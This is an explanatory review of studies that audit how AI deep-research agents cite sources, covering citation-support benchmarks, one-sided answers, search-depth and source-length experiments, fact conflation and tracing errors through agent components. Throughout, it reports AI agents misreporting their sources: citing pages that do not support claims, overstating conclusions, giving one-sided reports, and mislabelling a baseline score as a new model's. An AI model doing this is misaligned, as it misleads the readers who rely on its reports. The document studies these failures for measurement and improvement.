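A deep research report can contain more than a hundred cited statements, and an expert typically needs 30 to 60 minutes just to review one report thoroughly. Researchers therefore automate most of the checking. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, set 100 research tasks in 22 fields and checked the citations in three steps:

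1. A language model lists the factual statements in the report that have a citation, each paired with the address cited for it. If several statements give the same fact from the same page, it keeps one.
2. Software downloads the text of each page.
3. An AI judge decides whether the text supports the statement.

The judge's decisions produce two scores. Citation accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge accepts, averaged over the tasks. Effective citations is the average number of accepted pairs per report.

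| Agent (April–May 2025) | Citation accuracy | Effective citations |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |

The two scores need to be read together. Gemini's reports had by far the most supported statements, but each also had about 25 unsupported ones, judging by the figures, compared with three or four in Perplexity's. Neither score counts factual statements without a citation, so a report with one well-cited sentence and a hundred uncited ones could have a citation accuracy of 100%. These agents are long out of date, but *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same two scores.

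### Working links without support

In May 2026, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC published a larger comparison of models, *Cited but Not Verified*. They ran 14 models as research agents on 130 questions, with instructions on how to format citations and a minimum amount of searching. They gave each citation a pass or fail on three tests: whether the link works, whether the page is on the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supports the facts in the claim. A program checked the links, and an AI judged the other two.

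| Model | Link works | Relevant page | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open-weight) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

All 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored above 94% for working links and above 80% for relevance, but only 39% to 77% for support. The gap was clearest for GPT-5.4. Almost all of its links worked and nearly all led to a relevant page, but fewer than half of its citations passed the test for support.

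Newer models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.5. Some of these differences may be chance, because each model may have answered only 30 of the 130 questions. The paper reports how often each model produced a report with valid citations, and rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are possible with 30 questions but not with 130.

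Onweller and colleagues also conclude that models that cite more support their citations less well, perhaps because they have more material to keep track of. They found a similar decline when they let two of the models search more. But comparing different companies' models gives only weak evidence, since the models differ in many other ways. Singha Roy and colleagues found that systems citing more documents tended to overstate their conclusions more, but the relationship almost disappeared when they compared reports by the same system.

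### What counts as a failure

Onweller and colleagues call their third score factual accuracy, but it measures whether the cited page supports the claim. A citation fails if the page contradicts the claim or does not contain it, or if the judge is uncertain. GPT-5.4's score therefore does not show that half of its claims were false, or that its sources contradicted half of them.

Two features of the method probably make the scores too low. The first is that the software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that have no citation of their own. Suppose a report contains the sentences "Asthma is often hard to control. Doctors usually prescribe inhalers. The drug cut attacks by 12%," with a link to the trial page after the last one. The trial page supports only the last sentence, so the passage scores one out of three, although a reader might not have expected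 the link to cover the first two.

The rule is reasonable for a paragraph that summarizes a single source, and ignoring uncited sentences would let agents avoid scrutiny by citing less. But it can penalize a model that puts one link at the end of each paragraph more heavily than a model that cites every sentence, so part of the gap between models may come from their citation style.

The second feature is how much of the page the judge reads. For the relevance test, Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words. They do not mention a cut for the factual test, but in their outline of the software, both tests use the same stored page text. If the cut applies to both, the judge would see little more than the abstract and introduction of a scientific paper, and a correctly reported result from a later table would fail the factual test because the table was cut. The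 relevance score would change little, because the opening of a page usually reveals its topic. A cut could therefore cause some of the study's main finding, the gap between relevance and support.

It is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the third test 77% of the time under the same rules, so the judge had enough text to check most of its claims. Rerunning the factual test on full pages, with each citation applied only to its own sentence, would show how much of the gap remains.

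### How other benchmarks score citations

Two other benchmarks handle uncited sentences differently. For *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025), experts turned difficult exam questions into 50 report-writing tasks. A language model splits each report into single claims and sorts them by whether they have a source. If an uncited claim depends on an earlier sentence that has a citation, the claim inherits that citation.

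In their example, a report cites a source for the statement that some solar cells have passed 45% efficiency in laboratories. The next sentence attributes the increase to layers of different materials, and the software checks that claim against the same source. A later sentence states that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane. It depends on no cited sentence, so the software labels it as unsourced and does not check it.

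This method uses the meaning of the text, whereas Onweller's rule uses only the position of the citation. But it requires another judgment by a language model. If the model links a claim to the wrong earlier sentence, the claim will probably fail the check even if it is true.

Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScholar-Bench*, asked systems to write the "related work" section, which summarizes earlier research, for 63 recent computer science papers. Their measure of citation precision is lenient, because a citation passes if the source supports at least one claim in the sentence. For the stricter measure, claim coverage, a sentence passes only if sources support all of it. Those sources can be cited in the sentence itself or in the one before or after, and the description of the paper given to the system also counts as a source.

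The choice of rule can change the result completely. Suppose a report contains these three sentences, and page A gives the 12% and the six months but nothing else:

| | Sentence | Cited page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asthma is often hard to control. | none |
| 2 | The drug cut attacks by 12% and costs $40 a month. | A |
| 3 | The effect was gone at six months. | none |

| Measure | What it would score | Result |
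|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench, citation accuracy | The two facts in sentence 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Onweller and colleagues, facts supported | Sentences 1 and 2, both matched to A | 0 of 2 |
| DEER, claims supported | The two facts in sentence 2, and sentence 3, which inherits A | 2 of 3 |
| DeepScholar-Bench, citation precision | Whether A supports any part of sentence 2 | 1 of 1 |
| DeepScholar-Bench, claim coverage | All three sentences | 1 of 3 |

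The same passage scores anywhere from 0% to 100% depending on the benchmark, so a percentage from one of these benchmarks is meaningful only when compared with others from the same benchmark.

DEER combines its checks into scores out of 10. OpenAI's deep research agent scored 6.97 for information integrity, which covers whether claims are correct and whether their citations support them. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 6.92 with ordinary web search but 5.96 as a deep research agent, so the more elaborate process did not make its reports more faithful. Models without web access scored between 1.07 and 2.33.

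DeepScholar-Bench, unusually, includes a human comparison. Patel and colleagues estimate from a small sample checked by hand that the sections written by the papers' own authors would score about 90% for citation precision and 85% for claim coverage.

| Writer | Citation precision | Claim coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors (estimate) | 90% | 85% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 39.9% | 13.8% |
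| Search agent with o3 | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| Search agent with Claude Opus 4 | 70.1% | 76.0% |
| DeepScholar-ref with GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 | 94.4% | 89.5% |

OpenAI's agent included more of the essential facts than any other system, but its citations supported few of its sentences. DeepScholar-ref, which filters and ranks its sources before it writes, did about as well as people on citations. The researchers who built it also designed the test, which may have helped. But the 2025 models it used did much worse in a simpler agent, so the models' limits don't fully explain the poor citations in other reports.

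### Citations and support side by side

All these audits start from the citations in the report. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared every statement with every source the report listed, including sources the statement did not cite. This can distinguish a claim with the wrong link from a claim that none of the listed sources support.

The method fills in two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. The citation matrix records which sources each statement cites, and the support matrix records which sources an AI judge found to support it. The table below combines both for a short answer about the asthma drug. Source A is the trial, B and D are pharmacies' price lists, and C is about another drug in children.

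| Statement | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug cut attacks by 12%. | cited, supports | | | |
| The effect was gone at six months. | supports | | cited | |
| It costs $40 a month. | | cited, supports | | supports |
| It also works in children. | cited | | cited | |

Six of the eight DeepTRACE measures apply to this answer. The other two apply only to questions about debates.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
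|---|---|---|
| Relevant statements | Share of statements that help to answer the question | 4 of 4 |
| Unsupported statements | Share of relevant statements that no listed source supports | 1 of 4 |
| Uncited sources | Share of listed sources that no statement cites | 1 of 4 |
| Source necessity | Fewest sources that could support all the supported statements, as a share of those listed | 2 of 4 |
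| Citation accuracy | Share of citations whose source supports the statement | 2 of 5 |
| Citation thoroughness | Share of all supporting links between statements and sources that the answer cites | 2 of 4 |
| One-sided answer | The answer lacks either arguments for or arguments against | – |
| Overconfident answer | The answer is one-sided and uses the most confident language | – |

The agent misattributed the statement about six months and could have fixed it by linking to source A. The statement about children needs a new source or should be removed. Both count as failures in citation accuracy, but only the statement about children counts as unsupported.

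Some measures don't reward better citing. The answer would have to cite the second price list to get full marks for thoroughness, even though the citation would add nothing for the reader. Yet listing that source at all lowers the agent's score for source necessity.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked the public versions of nine search and research tools 303 questions and published the results as of 27 August 2025. They compared every statement with every source, which took about 80,000 checks.

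| Research agent | Unsupported statements | Uncited sources | Citation accuracy | One-sided answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 12.5% | 0.0% | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 53.6% | 14.5% | 50.3% | 80.1% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 74.6% | 66.3% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 32.6% | 62.1% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 97.5% | 57.5% | 58.0% | 63.1% |

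GPT-5's agent did far better than the rest, but its reports averaged 142 statements, so an unsupported rate of 12.5% still means roughly 15 unsupported statements in each. YouChat listed an average of 57 sources but never cited about 38 of them, which makes its reports look better researched than they are.

Some of the figures for unsupported statements may be wrong. Perplexity's reports had about seven relevant statements and six citations each. If 58% of the citations were accurate, three or four statements should have had support, but the paper reports that 97.5% were unsupported. Both figures could be right only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that did not help to answer the question. For both GPT-5's research agent and its ordinary web search, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%, although there is no reason they should.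 A calculation error seems possible. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text.

About 15% of the web addresses returned an error, often because of a paywall. The researchers excluded those pages, so a statement whose only support was behind a paywall would probably count as unsupported. This could raise the rates of unsupported statements somewhat, but not to 90%.

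These results also disagree with those of DeepResearch Bench from a few months earlier, where citation accuracy was 90.2% for Perplexity and 81.4% for Gemini. Perplexity's was 58.0% here. OpenAI's agent scored about the same in both but ranked last there and first here. The products had changed in between, and the questions and AI judges were different. Both suggest that research agents in 2025 often cited pages that did not support their statements, but neither reliably shows which agent did so least.

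### One-sided reports

A report can mislead even if every sentence has a source that supports it, because the agent may have chosen only sources that agree with each other. This is selective reporting across a whole report, and checks on individual citations cannot detect it.

DeepTRACE tests for one-sided answers with 168 questions on disputed subjects, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An answer is one-sided if it contains no arguments for the position in the question or none against it. One sentence for the other side is enough to pass, yet all five agents in the table failed on more than half of the questions.

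The wording of the questions partly explains the one-sided answers. A person asked why something cannot work might also give only reasons why it can't. But GPT-5's agent gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question, so two users with opposite views could each receive a long, well-cited report that confirmed what they already thought.

Longer research did not consistently reduce one-sided answers. Their share fell from 83.4% with Perplexity's ordinary search to 63.1% with its research agent, but rose from 48.7% with Bing's search to 94.8% with Copilot Think Deeper. The agents did use more cautious wording, which is an improvement but does not tell readers what the other side's evidence is. The share of Perplexity's answers that were both one-sided and highly confident fell from 81.6% to 5.6%.

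A research agent can also give balanced answers and still make many unsupported statements. In a later version of the paper, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues added ARI, another research agent from You.com. None of its answers were one-sided, and it cited all of its nearly 200 sources per report, but 62.9% of its relevant statements had no support.

### Pages read but not credited

Agents also read pages that they never credit. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied about 14,000 chatbot answers, not long research reports. Eleven models with web search gave these answers to real users in March and April 2025. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the number of pages cited from the number in the model's search log, and called the difference the attribution gap.

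| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Perplexity Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pages in the log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers with no citations | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Answers with no pages in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |

GPT-4o's gap of zero is probably misleading. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's logs omit most pages the model read but did not cite, because 7% of the pages it did cite were also missing from them. Gemini's 92% comes from answers given through Google's developer interface, and Google's consumer products may show more links.

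The gap is only a rough measure of what the researchers call exploitation of publishers, because they assume that every page in a log was relevant and that the model used it. An agent that opens ten pages and finds the answer on three has no reason to cite the other seven. Comparisons between models on the same question are more informative. For each additional page they visited, some models added 0.19 citations and others 0.45, so the companies' design choices evidently affect how much credit publishers get.

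If an agent takes a figure from one page but links to another that lacks it, the claim looks unsupported to a reader who checks the link, and the report may not list the real source. Strauss and colleagues did not test whether the cited pages supported the answers, so they cannot say how often this happened. They recommend that companies publish a standard log of every page a model retrieves and cites, so that readers can look for the missing source. The log would also reveal citations to pages the agent never opened, and Singha Roy and colleagues found many of these.

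### Agents from late 2026

Singha Roy and colleagues' October 2026 study of overstated conclusions seems to be the most recent audit of research agents from several companies. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini Deep Research ranked in the same order on all four sets of questions, which makes the ranking more believable than the largest set alone would.

| Agent | Conclusions materially stronger than the sources (range over four question sets) |
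|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| QUEST (open-source) | 55–73% |
| DR Tulu (open-source) | 59–69% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

The worst score, which includes conclusions with no support in the cited documents, was rare. It never exceeded about 1% for the OpenAI and Anthropic models, though it reached 7% for QUEST on one set. The agents far more often overstated a main conclusion that had some support than invented one.

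That does not show their citations have become more reliable since the earlier audits. The study compares a report's six or seven main conclusions with all the cited documents together, so a wrong link on an individual sentence would not affect the score. No audit of individual citations seems to have covered agents built on GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

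## Experiments that change what the agent reads

Audits show how often agents misreport their sources, but the agents they compare differ in many ways, so the results provide little evidence about causes. An experiment that changes one condition and keeps the rest fixed can provide more, and can overturn an explanation that seemed obvious.

In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had a GPT-5.4 agent answer 129 everyday questions. It cited 85.1% of the pages that it first saw at the top of a list of search results, but only 42.8% of those it first saw in fifth place. Search engines also put better pages first, so the gap could reflect page quality as well as rank. To isolate the effect of rank, the researchers replayed the saved conversations after swapping the positions of two pages that supported the same fact. Moving a page above the other raised its chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage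 points in the main test, but made no difference on average in a second test with 56 other pairs. Much of the 42-point gap therefore probably came from differences between the pages other than their rank.

### Search depth

Onweller and colleagues tested whether more searching leads to worse citations. They ran two agents with caps ranging from 2 to 150 tool calls, such as web searches, and scored the citations the same way as in their comparison of 14 models.

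The paper does not report how many checks (one sentence against one cited page) each score is based on. If each score is a simple share of the checks, the minimum number can be worked out from the percentage. For example, 78.6% requires at least 14 checks, because 11/14 is the fraction with the smallest denominator that rounds to it.

| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Minimum checks | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported | Minimum checks |
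|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 14 | 80.0% | 5 |
| 10 | 45.9% | 98 | 74.4% | 39 |
| 30 | 43.0% | 135 | 69.2% | 13 |
| 50 | 38.0% | 142 | 61.2% | 49 |
| 70 | 35.5% | 107 | 61.7% | 47 |
| 100 | 37.2% | 43 | 58.7% | 46 |
| 150 | 16.7% | 120 | 57.9% | 19 |

Between the lowest and highest limits, support fell by 61.9 points for GPT-5.4 and 22.1 points for Claude Opus 4.6. At every limit, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% led to a relevant page.

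The drop for Claude Opus 4.6 may be partly chance. If its 80.0% came from four successes in five checks, one more failure would have made it 60% and erased nearly the whole drop. GPT-5.4's drop is too large to dismiss as chance, but it is uneven. Support fell 33 points as the call limit rose from 2 to 10, only 9 points from 10 to 100, and 20 points from 100 to 150.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model makes more mistakes when it has more sources to combine. The decline could also come from longer reports. GPT-5.4's minimum rose from 14 checks to 98, which suggests that agents with a higher limit write more. Longer reports may have more uncited sentences per link, which the scoring method can penalize even if the model read every page correctly.

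The second is that longer research produces more detailed claims, which are easier to get wrong. After two searches, an agent may report only a drug's main result, while after 150 it may report side effects by age group. Such details are also more likely to be deep in the page, where the AI judge may not see them if the software cuts the text short.

The test by Onweller and colleagues suggests that a higher search limit lowers measured support, at least for GPT-5.4, but it does not show why. To isolate the effect of overload, they would have had to keep the claims fixed and add only sources, which they did not do.

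Outside such experiments, heavy searching can be a sign of a difficult question. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), GPT-5 consulted a median of 30 sources to write the reference for a popular paper and about 65 for a recent or little-cited one. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of web research in Korean, most models searched more on questions they got wrong. But doubling the limit from 10 to 20 searches lowered one model's accuracy by only 1 point and raised another's by only 4. In *DeepStress* (2026), higher limits helped some models answer correctly. The last two studies scored answers, not citations, so more searching could still make an agent's citations worse even if it improved the answers.

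### How much of each source the model sees

In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) varied how much text the model saw from each source. The model had 4 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop. The agent received the title and abstract of each of 63 recent papers on machine learning and language technology as a research question, and wrote a brief with citations. Chaganti treated the papers in each paper's reference list, 17.7 on average, as the right ones to cite.

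In one arm of the experiment, the model received those papers. In the other, it received whatever the agent's search found among 1,062 documents. Both arms showed the model only the first 400, 800, 1,200 or 1,500 characters of each source. Chaganti reports three scores:

- **Faithfulness** is the share of cited claims that the cited paper supports, as judged by an entailment classifier.
- **Citation recall** is the share of the right papers that the brief cites. This is not the measure of the same name that Liu and colleagues defined.
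- **Trustworthy coverage** is faithfulness multiplied by citation recall for each task, then averaged.

| Sources supplied | Characters of each | Faithfulness | Citation recall | Trustworthy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right papers | 400 | 36.7% | 62.5% | 22.5% |
| The right papers | 1,500 | 58.0% | 60.4% | 32.8% |
| Search results | 400 | 44.6% | 40.3% | 17.9% |
| Search results | 1,500 | 58.1% | 39.6% | 22.2% |

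Giving the model more text raised faithfulness by 21 points when it had the right papers and by 13.5 points when it had search results. Most of the gain came between 400 and 800 characters. The model also made more cited claims when it had more text, so the gain did not come from writing less.

At 1,500 characters, faithfulness was the same in both arms, although about 31% of the papers cited from search results were not on the reference list. Faithfulness measures only whether a claim matches the paper it cites. If a user asks about the asthma drug for adults, and the agent accurately reports a trial of another drug in children, that claim still scores as fully faithful. Search caused most of the loss in recall, because it found 43% of the right papers. The model cited more than 90% of those, however much of each paper it saw.

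At 400 characters, the model was less faithful with the right papers than with search results. Chaganti attributes this to the right papers leading the model to make harder claims than so little text could support. If so, changing the sources can lower faithfulness by changing what the model tries to claim, which may have happened in the search-depth test.

Chaganti also tried repairing shorter briefs after the model had written them, by deleting weak claims, rewriting them or attaching different citations. Each repair raised faithfulness from 43.7% to between 66% and 69%, but citation recall fell from 38.5% to between 27% and 30%. An agent can therefore improve its faithfulness by dropping relevant sources.

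A second judge, Vectara's HHEM classifier, also showed a benefit from more text, but it showed a four-point gap between the two arms at 1,500 characters. The judges disagreed on a quarter of the claims, and nobody compared either with human judgments on these papers. The study also used only one model and one random seed. Because the text always started at the beginning of the paper, the extra characters might have helped because they came from beyond the abstract, not because there were more of them. The reference lists are also an imperfect standard, since authors leave out relevant papers.

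The range is also narrow. Even 1,500 characters is only about 250 words, so the experiment shows that seeing too little text does harm, but it cannot rule out that long texts cause overload. Chaganti cites an earlier study, WebCiteS, in which replacing selected snippets with full pages made citations worse. But in Singha Roy and colleagues' tests with larger models, access to full documents reduced overstated claims.

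### Sources that disagree

An agent may read each page correctly and still give a misleading account of what they show together. For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions with about nine Google results each. Expert annotators sorted the questions by how their results disagreed, and the researchers defined what a good answer should do for each category.

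| Category | Questions | Example | A good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answers directly |
| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combines the partial answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Presents the debate neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Prefers the latest figure |
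| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignores the false source |

The researchers chose questions likely to produce conflicts, so the counts do not show how common each type is in ordinary searches.

Some apparent conflicts disappeared when the annotators read the full articles. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", Google's snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the dates belonged to different events in the company's history. An agent that read only the snippets could report a disagreement that does not exist, or attach a date to the wrong event.

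The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since replaced. With an ordinary prompt, they handled the conflict appropriately in 59% to 68% of cases. When the prompt named the conflict's true category, they did so in 88% to 91% of cases, an average gain of 24 points. The gain was largest for conflicting opinions, as the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning show.

| Category | Ordinary prompt | Model guesses the category first | Prompt names the true category |
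|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

The sources supported about 96% of this model's factual sentences with the ordinary prompt and 97% when the prompt named the category. Checking each sentence against the sources would therefore have missed the improvement. When the model handled conflicting opinions badly, it typically gave only one side or strongly favored one.

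The true category may also have hinted at the style of answer the AI judge would score highly. An agent on the open web has to work out the category itself, and the models got it right only 53% to 65% of the time. Even so, using the model's own guess doubled its score on conflicting opinions, so asking an agent to look for disagreement before it writes seems worthwhile.

Newer models, by contrast, may have more trouble weighing studies than reading them. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026) used an AI judge to diagnose 5,376 failed answers about conflicting medical studies. The judge attributed only 1.5% of the failures to misunderstood evidence and 69.2% to not choosing a main conclusion. In 28.5% of GPT-6.1 Terra's failures and 41.9% of Gemini 3.6 Flash's, the model reached a conclusion that had some support but differed from the expert reviewers'.

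### What makes models conflate facts

When agents conflate facts, they often attribute a real fact to the wrong subject. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numbers in papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. Of 53 numbers that human checkers found unsupported, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, run or measure. In some cases, the agent had reported the baseline model's score as the new model's. These findings don't show what causes conflation.

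In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested one likely cause of misreporting, a true fact about the wrong subject. For example, a question about California's minimum wage in 2015 might come with the 2016 figure. They gave six open-weight models 959 multiple-choice questions and looked at the ones each model could answer correctly without any accompanying text.

| Text supplied | Models switched to the wrong answer it suggested |
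|---|---|
| True fact about another person, place or year | 29.3% |
| The same, plus the right fact | 0.9% |
| False statement about the right subject | 75.4% |
| The same, plus the right fact | 21.0% |

A near miss therefore caused errors mainly when the right source was missing. An agent that has found the trial in 900 children but not the one in adults may be more likely to mix them up than an agent that has read both. The order of the passages hardly mattered for near misses. But when the text contained both a false statement and the right fact, models chose the false answer in 38.1% of cases if the false statement came first and 3.9% if it came second.

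The models often failed to detect the mismatch. When asked separately whether the near miss applied to the question, they correctly rejected it only 62.4% of the time. Even when they rejected it, they chose its answer for 20.3% of the questions. An instruction to use only applicable text halved these errors, mostly because the models declined to answer. It also lowered accuracy from 98.8% to 93.8% when the right fact was also present.

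The models were small, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and each text was a single claim that stated its subject explicitly. Conflation could be more common in long reports, where the year or the patient group may be several paragraphs away from the number.

Similar documents seem to cause more trouble than unrelated ones. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, model the problem as a competition for the model's attention, and derive an upper limit on accuracy:

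Accuracy ≤ a + (1 − a) × pᴺ

Here a is the accuracy the model could reach without using the right passage, N is the number of competing passages, and p is the chance that a given competitor does not draw attention away from the right passage. If a is 20% and p is 99%, accuracy can be at most 92% with 10 competitors and 49% with 100. The formula assumes that competitors act independently, and N counts only passages similar enough to compete, so a long input full of unrelated text may do little harm. In a test of three models with inputs of fixed length, accuracy fell most when the distracting passages had the same format as the right one.

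*Unable to Forget* (2025) found a similar pattern when a model had to report the latest of several values for the same item, such as successive blood pressure readings. Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of earlier values doubled.

*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) varied number, similarity and order separately in reasoning puzzles for five small models. Similar distractors lowered accuracy when they suggested a competing rule or calculation, but not when the question named the people or things that identified the right passage. A research agent might therefore make fewer mistakes if its notes kept the study's name beside every number, though the experiment did not test that.

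Shuffling had a much larger effect when it mixed sentences from different problems. Accuracy on math problems fell from 89.5% to 76.3% when sentences were shuffled only within each problem, and to 55.1% when they were mixed across problems. The mixed version resembles an agent's notes when findings from several pages have lost their labels, although these models were solving puzzles and did not have to cite anything.

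### Which causal claims have support

| Causal claim | Support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing more of each source improves fidelity | Good, up to 1,500 characters | One small model |
| Identifying the type of conflict helps a model report it | Good | Older models, and answers much shorter than a research report |
| A similar fact misleads a model when the right source is missing | Good | Small models and multiple-choice questions |
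| Similar passages cause more errors than unrelated text | Moderate | Retrieval tests and puzzles, not cited reports |
| A higher search limit lowers fidelity | Weak to moderate | Two models, few checks and reports of different lengths |
| Information overload causes that decline | Weak | No test with the same claims and more sources |

Many of these experiments also measured each condition only once. When Selvam and Ghosh had GPT-5.4 rewrite answers from identical input, 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a page changed. Small differences between conditions could therefore easily be noise.

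No experiment seems to have directly tested whether giving a current research agent more documents, or more similar ones, causes it to conflate them in its cited reports. An experiment could give an agent one trial to summarize, add similar trials one at a time, and count how often the agent attributes a number from one trial to another.

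## Where in the agent the error arises

A wrong sentence in a report can come from a bad page summary, a muddled note or a mistake in writing the final draft. Readers can't tell which from the finished report, but many agents keep logs of each component's inputs and outputs, and researchers have used such logs to trace errors to their origin. Researchers have also examined the internal activity of small models as the models attach citations.

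### Testing each component against its own input

In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues traced errors in the three open-source agents that had ranked highest on DeepResearch Bench that May: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent, and TrajectoryKit. All three divide the work similarly. A searcher condenses the pages a search engine returns, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assigns tasks and assembles the final report. In MS-Agent, a reporter also drafts the chapters.

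For each sentence a component wrote, an AI judge compares the sentence with the material that component received, not with the original web pages. The test treats that material as correct. If a searcher invents a fact and a researcher copies it, the researcher passes and the searcher fails. A sentence can fail in four ways:

- **Hallucination:** The component's input does not fully support the sentence.
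- **Uncited input reliance:** The input supports the sentence, but some of the text it depends on had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** Cited input supports the sentence, but the sentence has no citation of its own.
- **Insufficient citations:** The sentence has citations but lacks one that it needs.

One sentence in the study, written by a researcher component, reported that PwC's US firm would invest $1 billion in AI over three years, and that this was roughly 0.5% of annual fee income. It cited PwC's press release. The method handles it in five steps:

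1. A language model copies out every passage in the researcher's input that supports any part of the sentence. The press release gives the $1 billion, and a LinkedIn post and a PwC article give the 0.5%. Together they support the whole sentence, so it is not a hallucination.
2. The model identifies which citation belongs to each passage.
3. It discards passages without a citation and tests for support again. The sentence still passes.
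4. It identifies the citations on the sentence itself and finds only the press release.
5. It keeps only the passages whose citations the sentence includes, and tests a last time. The press release does not contain the 0.5%, so the verdict is "insufficient citations".

This is a misattribution, because the researcher had a source for the 0.5% but linked to a different page.

The method traces errors back from the final report, starting with sentences that need a citation but are not supported by the pages they cite. It uses the page text saved in the log, so a paywall or a later edit cannot cause a false alarm. It tests the orchestrator first. If the sentence fails this test, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator and stops. If the sentence passes, the method tests the component that wrote the supporting passages, and continues back until it finds an error or reaches an original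 page.

### Which components made the errors

On 20 questions, citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The table shows how often each component erred in a sample of its sentences, and how many of the final report's errors began with it.

| Component | Model | Sampled sentences with an error | Share of final report's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q searcher (summaries of several pages) | Tavily's search service | 62.0% | 0.4% |
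| AI-Q researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent searcher (single-page summaries) | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% | 0% |
| MS-Agent researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% | 0% |
| MS-Agent reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit searcher (single-page summaries) | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% | 0% |
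| TrajectoryKit researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | 100% |

The judge's labels matched those of human annotators for 76% of a small sample, so small differences between components mean little.

Components that handled one page at a time made the fewest errors. Besides the one-page summaries in the table, these included word-for-word snippets, which had error rates of 3.8% in AI-Q and 6.4% in MS-Agent. The AI-Q summaries with the 62.0% error rate each covered at most three search results, so even a few pages may be enough to cause errors. But the search company Tavily wrote those summaries with its own system, so they differ from the one-page components in more than the number of pages.

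Hirsch and colleagues attribute the gap between the two single-page summarizers to the weaker model in TrajectoryKit. Page length could also contribute. TrajectoryKit gives its model up to 200,000 characters of a page, while MS-Agent stops at 50,000 and forwards very short pages without summarizing them.

AI-Q's orchestrator accounted for about 200 (84.7%) of the 236 errors that the method traced, although it erred less than half as often per sentence as the researcher. One reason is that readers see everything the orchestrator writes, while many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report. The method also works backwards and stops at the first failure it finds. If both components made an error, the method attributes it only to the orchestrator, so it may understate the researcher's contribution.

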